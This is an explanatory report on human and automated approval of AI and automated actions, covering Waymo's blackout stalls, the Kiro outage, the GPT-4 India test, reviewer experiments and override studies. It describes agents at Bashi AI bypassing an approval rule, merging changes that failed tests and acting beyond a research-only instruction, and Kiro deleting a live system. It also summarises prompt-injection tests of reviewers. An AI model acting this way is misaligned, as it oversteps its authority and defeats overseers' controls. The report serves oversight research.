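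Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions the cars send, and a car can use or reject the answer. The staff are formally advisers, but when a car won't cross a junction until someone replies, it is in effect waiting for approval.

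When traffic lights lose power, Waymo's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. At first most of Waymo's driverless cars handled the outage. At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that by the evening the cars were sending far more requests for confirmation, replies had slowed, and cars sat at dark junctions while traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

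Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, it also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is almost certainly a count of these stops rather than of cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, an average of about two long stops per car.

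People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, about 4% of the stops. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The emergency services also struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. According to Waymo, the same surge in requests that stranded the cars also slowed the hotline, which was the main route for reporting them. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, got through by calling Waymo's chief executive directly (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), but a city can't rely on that as its escalation procedure.

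### Why stopping was not a safe default

The cars failed closed, so they didn't cross when no answer came. Software that refuses a purchase order leaves the money in the bank, but a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard, and each additional stopped car adds to the harm. This harm belongs in B, the timeout rule's term for the harm from not acting, and B can be very large on a street full of ambulances and fire engines.

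A *minimal risk condition* is the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard should set a minimum level of safety for that state. If a car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably rate it level 3 on the industry's automation scale, meaning it still depends on a person to take over. Waymo's cars are supposed to be level 4, meaning they can reach safety by themselves.

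Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could receive its answer and still be stuck behind one that hadn't. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on cars that can't move anyway. They should start with whichever car is blocking the others or an ambulance. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suspected that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

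It would have been better for a car to default either to pulling over before asking staff, though on a congested street there may be nowhere to go, or to crossing as if at a four-way stop, which it was already able to do. The 7,000 successful crossings give the second option some support. They don't prove it safe, because Waymo's figure doesn't separate the crossings that staff had confirmed from the rest, and the cars presumably asked about the harder junctions.

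Waymo could also have acted sooner across the whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo told the supervisors that it kept operating because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. A limit set in advance would have removed the need to guess. For example, Waymo could stop taking new rides in the area and let existing trips finish once the average wait for a reply passed two minutes.

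Since the blackout, Waymo has given its cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer questions to staff. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company now keeps a line open to the city during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. These changes are sensible, but the software update covers only one kind of question. An earthquake or a flood could cause hundreds of cars to send other questions at once, and the number of staff available to answer them would matter again.

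Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo needed 20 more people that night or 200 without knowing how many requests came in and how long each one waited. Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, claiming that it was a trade secret, and it declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, conceded in a filing that San Francisco's own records were also incomplete. In March 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

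### Approvals that an agent filed through a person's account

At Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyse borrowers' finances, AI agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and nobody can now tell which of those approvals a person had decided to give. *Who Approved This?* (Bashi, 2026) examines all 786 changes that the company merged into its product's code between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Adam Manji Bashi, the technical lead, wrote the study, which is largely about approvals from Bashi's own account.

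The company's rule was a form of *separation of duties*: whoever makes a change can't also approve it, so a mistake or fraud has to get past two people. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. The audit standard calls for companies to authorise, test and approve their changes. It doesn't require a second person to do the approving, but Bashi AI chose to offer a second person's approval as its evidence.

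The company kept its code on GitHub, where a developer submits a change as a *pull request*, someone else approves it, automatic tests run, and someone *merges* it into the main version. GitHub enforces the requirement that someone else approve the change by checking that the approval comes from a different account. But the company's agents, sessions of Claude Code, had no accounts of their own. They wrote code, submitted reviews and merged changes while logged in as the three people on the engineering team.

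One of Bashi's sessions had the job of reviewing the two engineers' pull requests and approving them through Bashi's account. Most of these approvals went through a script that first checked whether the tests had passed. Between 28 September and 16 October, the account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted the approval every time.

From 3 October, GitHub enforced the rule continuously on the main version, and the company merged 263 changes into it, not counting routine updates by a bot. In 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using Bashi's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried signs of an agent's work, although GitHub's record showed one person checking another's code.

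### Checking each merge

Bashi used GitHub's records to check, in four steps, whether every merge had met the rule, rather than relying on GitHub to have enforced it.

1. Collect the approvals that came before the merge from any account other than the author's. Leave out those that GitHub cancelled or that the reviewer later replaced.
2. Require at least one of them to name the exact version of the code that went in.
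3. Find the runs of the required test on that version that started before the merge, and take the latest.
4. Require that run to have passed, and to have finished before the merge.

Developers often edit a change after someone has approved it. On protected branches, GitHub then cancels the old approval, and from 28 September it did so for about a quarter of the pull requests. A test that passes ten minutes after a merge can't have justified the decision to merge.

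| Period | Merges | Valid approval of the exact version | Passed the whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, before the team worked under the rule | 391 | 105 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October, with exceptions | 59 | 41 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, all merges | 273 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| From 3 October, main version only | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

The check found several ways the rule had been bypassed. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. An agent could do this because Bashi's account had permission both to change the rules and to approve changes under them. On 1 October, another script relied on a summary of the test results instead of the required test. It merged four changes and recorded them as passing, although three had failed the test and the fourth had no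 test run before the merge.

On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approvals no longer matched the code, and the tests hadn't started. These merges broke no rule, because they went into working copies that the rule didn't cover. When the combined change reached the main version, GitHub required a new approval and a new test.

But all 71 merges that rested on an agent's approval also passed the check. The check can establish that the right accounts acted in the right order on the right version, but not that a person decided anything.

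### What the records leave out

Bashi had decided some of the approvals that the agent submitted and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. The number of merges without a human decision could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 71. The saved transcripts show the agent's review and the command it issued, but not whether Bashi read the code.

The other 192 merges may not have had a careful human review either. One engineer told Bashi that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides. The engineer does exercise judgement, but may miss whatever the agents missed. The other engineer said review mattered most when it tested the code against something beyond the changes, such as extreme values. Both were answering questions from their own manager, which may have made them less critical.

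Software can also drop the conditions a person attaches to an approval. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix. An approver with a condition should therefore refuse the request until the condition is met.

Nobody else could see that Bashi had delegated the approvals, because the account name hid the delegate. The company also presented these approvals as a second person's check, and an auditor would have taken them as such. Bashi could reply that a technical lead is entitled to delegate, and the paper describes the arrangement as intended. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes were already in the live product.

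Written instructions did little to limit the agents' authority. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Bashi later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents, but technical controls fully backed only three.

Bashi mainly recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people. The list is needed because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Only people should be able to change the protection rules. They should also record their decisions through a channel that no agent can use, since an agent could otherwise write the record itself. Most of this advice is untested, and three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using Bashi's account.

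The study covers one small company and only two weeks of full enforcement. Bashi chose which incidents to describe, and Claude, the model behind the agents, helped with the analysis and the writing. The central count is still credible because it comes from GitHub's records and saved transcripts and is unfavorable to its author. The paper doesn't trace any fault in the product to the 71 merges, so it is evidence of a control that had stopped working as described, but not of the damage this can do.

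### Kiro and the AWS outage

The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, did involve damage, but the people who know the details disagree about the cause. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Kiro internally. Two safeguards should have applied to a risky change. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, unless the user has configured it otherwise, and AWS engineers normally need a second person's approval.

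In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that AWS customers use, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

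Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected, and the company says the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a command typed by hand. Amazon describes the outage as brief. It affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second outage involving an AI tool affected AWS.

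The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. If the engineer's role was too broad, Kiro inherited permissions that AWS never meant either of them to have. This is the same mistake as letting the retailer's reporting manager approve deletions because an outdated list still includes their name. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the system, but it does not explain what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation. Either the engineer approved the deletion, or someone had configured Kiro not to ask.

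The remedy depends on whether the engineer approved the deletion. If so, AWS needed a second reviewer who would question it. If Kiro never prompted for approval, AWS needed to stop staff from switching off the prompt on live systems. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which would help in both cases, provided the reviewer sees the specific action. Reviewing an engineer's access once and then letting the agent do anything within it would not have prevented this outage.

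Neither side is a neutral source. The employees were anonymous, Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and its full review of the incident is internal. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but one outage is not enough to tell whether they are.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the companies agree on capability levels, and a model that reaches one of them needs a review before its first release or before either company builds it into a product. Microsoft names GPT-4 as one of the models that went through this process.

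In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users didn't know about it. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, adds that Microsoft first denied the story and then confirmed it. The confirmation is the strongest evidence here, because Microsoft had reason to keep denying the story.

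The argument that a limited test isn't a release would be a weak defence for Microsoft, because the review exists to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it, and people who use a search engine are members of the public. Although the board's later review of GPT-4 could approve the wider launch, it came too late to protect people who had already used the model.

Whoever approved the test at Microsoft may have had Microsoft's full authority, but the agreement required both partners to decide jointly. The board also seems to have had no practical means of stopping the test, because Microsoft already had the model. A company that shares a model before a board review could withhold the access keys until the board approves.

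Complaints about the Bing chatbot from users in India aren't good evidence that skipping the review hurt anyone. In February 2023, the chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it was in love with him, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had met a similarly hostile version months earlier. But Microsoft told Semafor that its chatbot tests in India had begun in late 2020 with older models, so the complaints may have had nothing to do with GPT-4.

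### Approvers with a stake in the result

The evidence on conflicts of interest is weaker. A convincing case would show that an approver who stood to gain made the decision, and that an independent person would probably have decided differently, but the closest case falls well short of this.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that its CEO, Sam Altman, had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A CEO usually wants a product to launch on time, so a CEO who decides that it needs no safety review has a conflict of interest.

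Murati gave this evidence under oath, which gives it some weight, but it is one person's account in a bitter dispute. It concerns whether Altman's statement was true, not why he made it or whether the company released the model without a review. Piedmont Exedra covered the testimony of David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers had hired, on what it would mean for a nonprofit to release a model without a review. Schizer was asked to assume the facts, so his opinion can't confirm them.

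Of the 263 merges into Bashi AI's main version, 185 were changes that Bashi's agents had submitted and one of the two engineers had approved. Bashi manages both engineers, and reviewing their manager's work gives them a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pressures them. GitHub's rule doesn't detect this conflict because it checks only that the submitter and approver use different accounts.

It is unknown whether the engineers were lenient. One test would be to compare how often they ask for corrections to Bashi's changes and to each other's, adjusting for difficulty. But only seven of the merges rested on one engineer's approval of the other's work, which is far too few for a comparison.

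## Experiments on human and automated reviewers

Experiments can show whether a different reviewer would have decided better, which incidents seldom reveal. Researchers can plant a dangerous request and see which reviewers stop it, or randomly choose whose decision takes effect. AI companies have used planted requests to compare people with automated reviewers, which matters when a human approver is absent. Economists and statisticians have used random assignment to test whether people's overrides help.

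### One dangerous command

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its automated reviewer with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

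The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often each caught commands the other missed, so readers can calculate how often both, only one or neither blocked a command.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
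| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers rarely caught commands that the automated reviewer missed, although people often defend human approval on those grounds. They blocked 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer never drops below 20%, so even fresh testers did worse than Turan assumed an exhausted reviewer would. Fewer requests might have helped, but testers would still have missed about five dangerous commands in six. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared,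 and testers whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

The study probably understates how well a real approver would do. The code wasn't the testers' own, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. An engineer who sees a command to delete their own company's database has far more reason to stop. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. The study doesn't report how often the human or automated reviewers blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic separately measured a false alarm rate of 0.4%, which suggests that its reviewer is much more selective than that.

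The gap is 75 percentage points, so the automated reviewer would probably still do better on routine prompts in real projects. But 13.6% is a poor guide to how the retailer's head of database operations would handle a single request to delete live records.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic sees the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the approval rate alone doesn't, because OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, also approves about 99% of requests.

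Part of the gap between prompts and plans has nothing to do with safety. A user can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, and changing course is easy before the work has begun. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one command, which the user may not fully understand and has often seen in some form before. Still, the 39% suggests that people engage with a request when it is rare and concerns something they have a view on. The retailer could therefore ask its approver to review the agent's whole clean-up plan once, instead of 40 separate commands, provided software then keeps the agent to the plan.

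For many users, the alternative to automated review was no review. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point either switched off nearly all of Claude Code's checks or told it to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with those checks off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

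### Planted attacks and overeager agents

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's automated reviewer on requests that people had approved during the company's own coding sessions. The test had no human comparison group. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests. The result doesn't show how many of the other 0.9% were false alarms and how many were mistakes by the people who had approved them.

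Real cases of dangerous actions were too rare, so the team tested the reviewer on artificial ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of *overeager* actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The team also tested *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The reviewer refused 99.3% of the injected actions that would have run an attacker's code, exposed secrets or uploaded data, but only 90.2% when the team added deletions and data tampering. The team regards most of the misses in that wider test as too minor to block, but that judgement comes from the product's developers.

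The reviewer saves people a lot of time. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's *sandbox*, a restricted workspace where it needs no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and turned to the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

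Trębacz and colleagues also report that attackers in OpenAI's own tests misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have refused. The company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer guarantees. The reviewer also doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, since such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

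Outside testers found weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened its reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic then paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's reviewer.

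Those results are weaker evidence about the two reviewers than they seem. With the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so Anthropic's reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on the OpenAI model succeeded, and OpenAI's reviewer prevented about 70% of those. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better.

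### Standing in for an absent approver

When an approver is away, the alternatives to using an automated reviewer are to ask a delegate, wait longer or refuse the action. An automated reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten can be better than all three if the delegate is also away and delay is harmful.

The retailer's rollback on a quiet night is a useful test. It had a 2% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, and refusing it cost about $400, so the agent should refuse if nobody answers. Suppose an automated reviewer misses a share m of harmful rollbacks and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The chance that a rollback it has approved is harmful is then

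0.02m / (0.02m + 0.98 × 0.996).

If m is 11%, as in Anthropic's study, this is about 0.22%. The expected cost of proceeding falls from $1,000 to about $112, so the agent should go ahead. The same is true as long as the reviewer catches more than about 61% of harmful rollbacks.

However, these tests don't justify assuming that an automated reviewer would catch that many harmful rollbacks. The commands in Anthropic's study were visibly dangerous, whereas a rollback that will corrupt orders may be word for word the same as one that won't. An automated reviewer can readily detect when an action doesn't match the request. At Anthropic, for example, the reviewer stopped an agent from granting full control of an account when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data. But it would probably miss that last month's orders use a format the older software can't read, unless someone had given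 it that information.

Replacing a person with a model also removes independent judgement. If the agent and its reviewer come from the same company, they may miss the same problems. A trick that fools the reviewer once may also work on every organisation that uses it, whereas human approvers make different mistakes from one another. But a person's independence adds little if they aren't paying attention, as the testers' six extra catches show, and much more if they know something the software doesn't.

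The loss of accountability is harder to make up for. A human approver can explain a decision, and the organisation can discipline them for a reckless one. If the retailer lets a model approve requests, the person who switched it on has in effect decided those requests in advance. The retailer should record that person's name, check that they had the authority to approve such actions, and set limits as it would for a human delegate. When a decision about someone requires meaningful human involvement, as some do under UK data protection law, an automated reviewer can't provide it, however accurate it is.

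Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who reviews three important changes a day to a system they know is in a very different position from those testers. Some of Anthropic's customers already do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure because "you're still responsible for what happens". An engineer at another company, Garner Health, doesn't let the automated reviewer approve messages to other people.

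For the retailer, an automated reviewer can reasonably stand in for a human approver on reversible actions whose dangers are visible in the request itself, but deleting 4,000 customer records should wait for a person.

### Retailers that ignored some overrides at random

An approver who keeps rejecting a system's recommendations may know better than the system or may only think so. One way to find out is to let people override as usual and then ignore some of their overrides at random.

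An American car parts retailer introduced a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept those products on the shelves. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company then ran a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. It followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

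Kesavan and Kushwaha found in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that merchants' overrides of the tool cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are older products, on which the tool did better than the merchants.

The researchers attribute the buyers' gains on new parts to their ability to ask suppliers how a part is selling when the tool has no sales history to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts, so suppliers see the demand before other shops do. George Mason University reports that buyers and suppliers often exchange such information. If the company had looked only at the buyers' override rate or the average loss, it might have stopped them from overriding the tool and lost the gains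 on new parts.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers can override it with a larger one. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm may not detect, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

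In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, Zalando blocked only the overrides that it expected to do badly, based on the profit margins it predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking them raised profits. In the second, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, Zalando blocked overrides of every kind. Revenue fell, and there was no significant effect on profit on average, but the overrides that Zalando expected to do well did raise profits.

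The prediction is the most useful part of the Zalando study, because it lets a company question weak overrides without blocking the rest. It may be harder to copy elsewhere, because Zalando can measure the profit on each product within weeks, whereas the retailer may never find out whether a deletion its administrator rejected would have done harm. People at both companies could override in only one direction, by keeping a product or lowering a price, so the results may not apply to overrides in the other direction.

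### Judges and bail recommendations

A court can't ignore a judge's decision at random, so researchers have instead randomized whether the judge sees a recommendation. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first field experiment of this kind on AI risk scores in court, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

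When a judge requires bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) get round this by using the random assignment of hearings to have the PSA or not. Both groups of hearings should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the share of people who are released and behave well is two percentage points lower with the PSA, then the share needlessly required to post bail must be two points higher. The researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing which individuals it affected.

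*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. The table compares judges' decisions with the PSA recommendation in 1,891 Wisconsin cases and 9,855 Utah cases.

| Trial | Judge harsher than the recommendation | Judge more lenient | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, judge didn't see it | 9.4% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
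| Wisconsin, judge saw it | 7.4% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah, judge didn't see it | 52.7% | 5.0% | 57.7% |
| Utah, judge saw it | 46.1% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

A decision is an override only if the judge saw the recommendation. The other rows show how often judges' decisions differed from recommendations they had not seen, and those rates are higher. Most of the overrides therefore seem to be ordinary differences of opinion rather than reactions against the software. An organisation can make the same comparison by asking approvers to decide a sample of cases before they see the recommendation.

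Judges mostly overrode the PSA to be more lenient in Wisconsin and harsher in Utah, although both states used the same scores. The judges, the cases and the local rules all differed, so any of these differences could explain Utah's 52% override rate.

In Wisconsin, judges with the PSA made about as many mistakes as judges without it, and they didn't become reliably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. But the judge's overrides, taken together, spared some people bail when they would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same data to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. The data favour the judge over the PSA alone if one considers needlessly requiring bail at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court.

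These results come from about 40% of the Wisconsin cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the PSA shifted judges' decisions modestly but had no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. With the PSA, 28% of people had a new arrest or similar incident, compared with 27% without it. The researchers suspect that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail made little difference. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect overrides could not have reduced crime or missed court dates by much, although they could have spared people the cost of bail.

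In Utah, the PSA made judges less harsh, so decisions made with it look better the more weight one gives to the harm of bail. Imai and colleagues found that for some weightings the data couldn't show whether decisions were better with or without it. Police later rearrested 14.8% of the people from whom judges required bail against the PSA's recommendation, compared with 11.8% of those whom both the judge and the PSA favoured releasing. The judges may have noticed some risks that the scores didn't reflect, but most of the people who faced bail because of an override were not rearrested, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such raw figures.

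### Child protection and environmental enforcement

Overrides did better in a Colorado county where social workers had information that the algorithm lacked by design. Teams of about five decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each family's children, 4,681 in all. The score predicts the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years. It uses records such as the family's past contact with child protection, but not the new allegation, which only the team considers.

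The score isn't a recommendation, but a team that doesn't investigate a complaint about a high-scoring child is in effect overriding the score. A team can have good reasons to do so. A family with a long record may receive a high score when the new complaint doesn't describe anything the law counts as abuse or neglect. Conversely, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record.

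Teams with the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose better which children to investigate. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. A combined index of possible harm also fell, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The clearest evidence on overrides concerns children with the top score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams worked without the score, but only 0.1 above average when they had it. This suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which high-scoring children were safe to leave alone, though the comparison involves few children and the difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

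Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have fared no better than they did when teams used the score freely. The estimates favour the teams, but the difference in children's health isn't statistically significant, so they don't prove that discretion was better. They do suggest that forcing the teams to follow the score would have brought little benefit.

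Seeing a risk score moved supervisors' decisions closer to it in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals of children to the county over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Supervisors could still disagree with the score, but the trial can't establish whether their remaining overrides helped, because the county followed all of them.

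In an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomised whether analysts received their cases from a manager or from an algorithm. With the algorithm, the share of cases that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not. Where managers assign work this way, the most experienced reviewers get the hardest cases, so ranking reviewers by override rate alone could make an organisation's best reviewers look like poor ones.

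## What records show about people who often override

Few organisations can ignore overrides at random, as the car parts retailer did, but most keep records of them. These records are hard to interpret because reviewers receive different cases, and because there is usually no way to see how the option a reviewer rejected would have turned out. Researchers have partly worked around both problems in hiring, bail, child protection and prescribing. The tools they studied are simpler than today's language models: a questionnaire, statistical risk scores, and alerts that mostly follow fixed rules.

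### Managers who hire against a test's advice

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they preferred. After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

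The researchers measured how long each worker stayed. Turnover was expensive because the companies paid for training that often lasted several weeks, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The study's version of an override is an *exception*, in which a manager hires someone with a lower score while someone with a higher score goes unhired. Some applicant pools offer more chances to do this than others, and a pool of green applicants offers none. The researchers therefore divided the exceptions in each pool by the largest number possible there:

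exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / maximum,

where Y and R are the yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the green and yellow applicants passed over. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes 7 exceptions. Hiring four reds ahead of all 15 greens and yellows would have made 60, so the rate is 7/60, or 12%. If the fourth hire had been red, the rate would have been 12/60, or 20%. The average was 22%, but because it is a share of the possible exceptions, it can't be compared with the senior administrator's 82%.

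Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location whose applicant pools were similar in size and mix of scores, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. Introducing the test had increased the average time workers stayed by about a quarter, but locations with exception rates one standard deviation above average lost more than half of that gain.

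The companies' data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the record would wrongly show an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also checked whether managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. Among 62,427 workers whose hourly output they could see, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

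Managers who hired a red applicant over a green or yellow one don't seem to have spotted hidden talent in the red or a problem with the applicant they passed over. Some of the applicants who were passed over got a job at the same location in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed in the job 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of.

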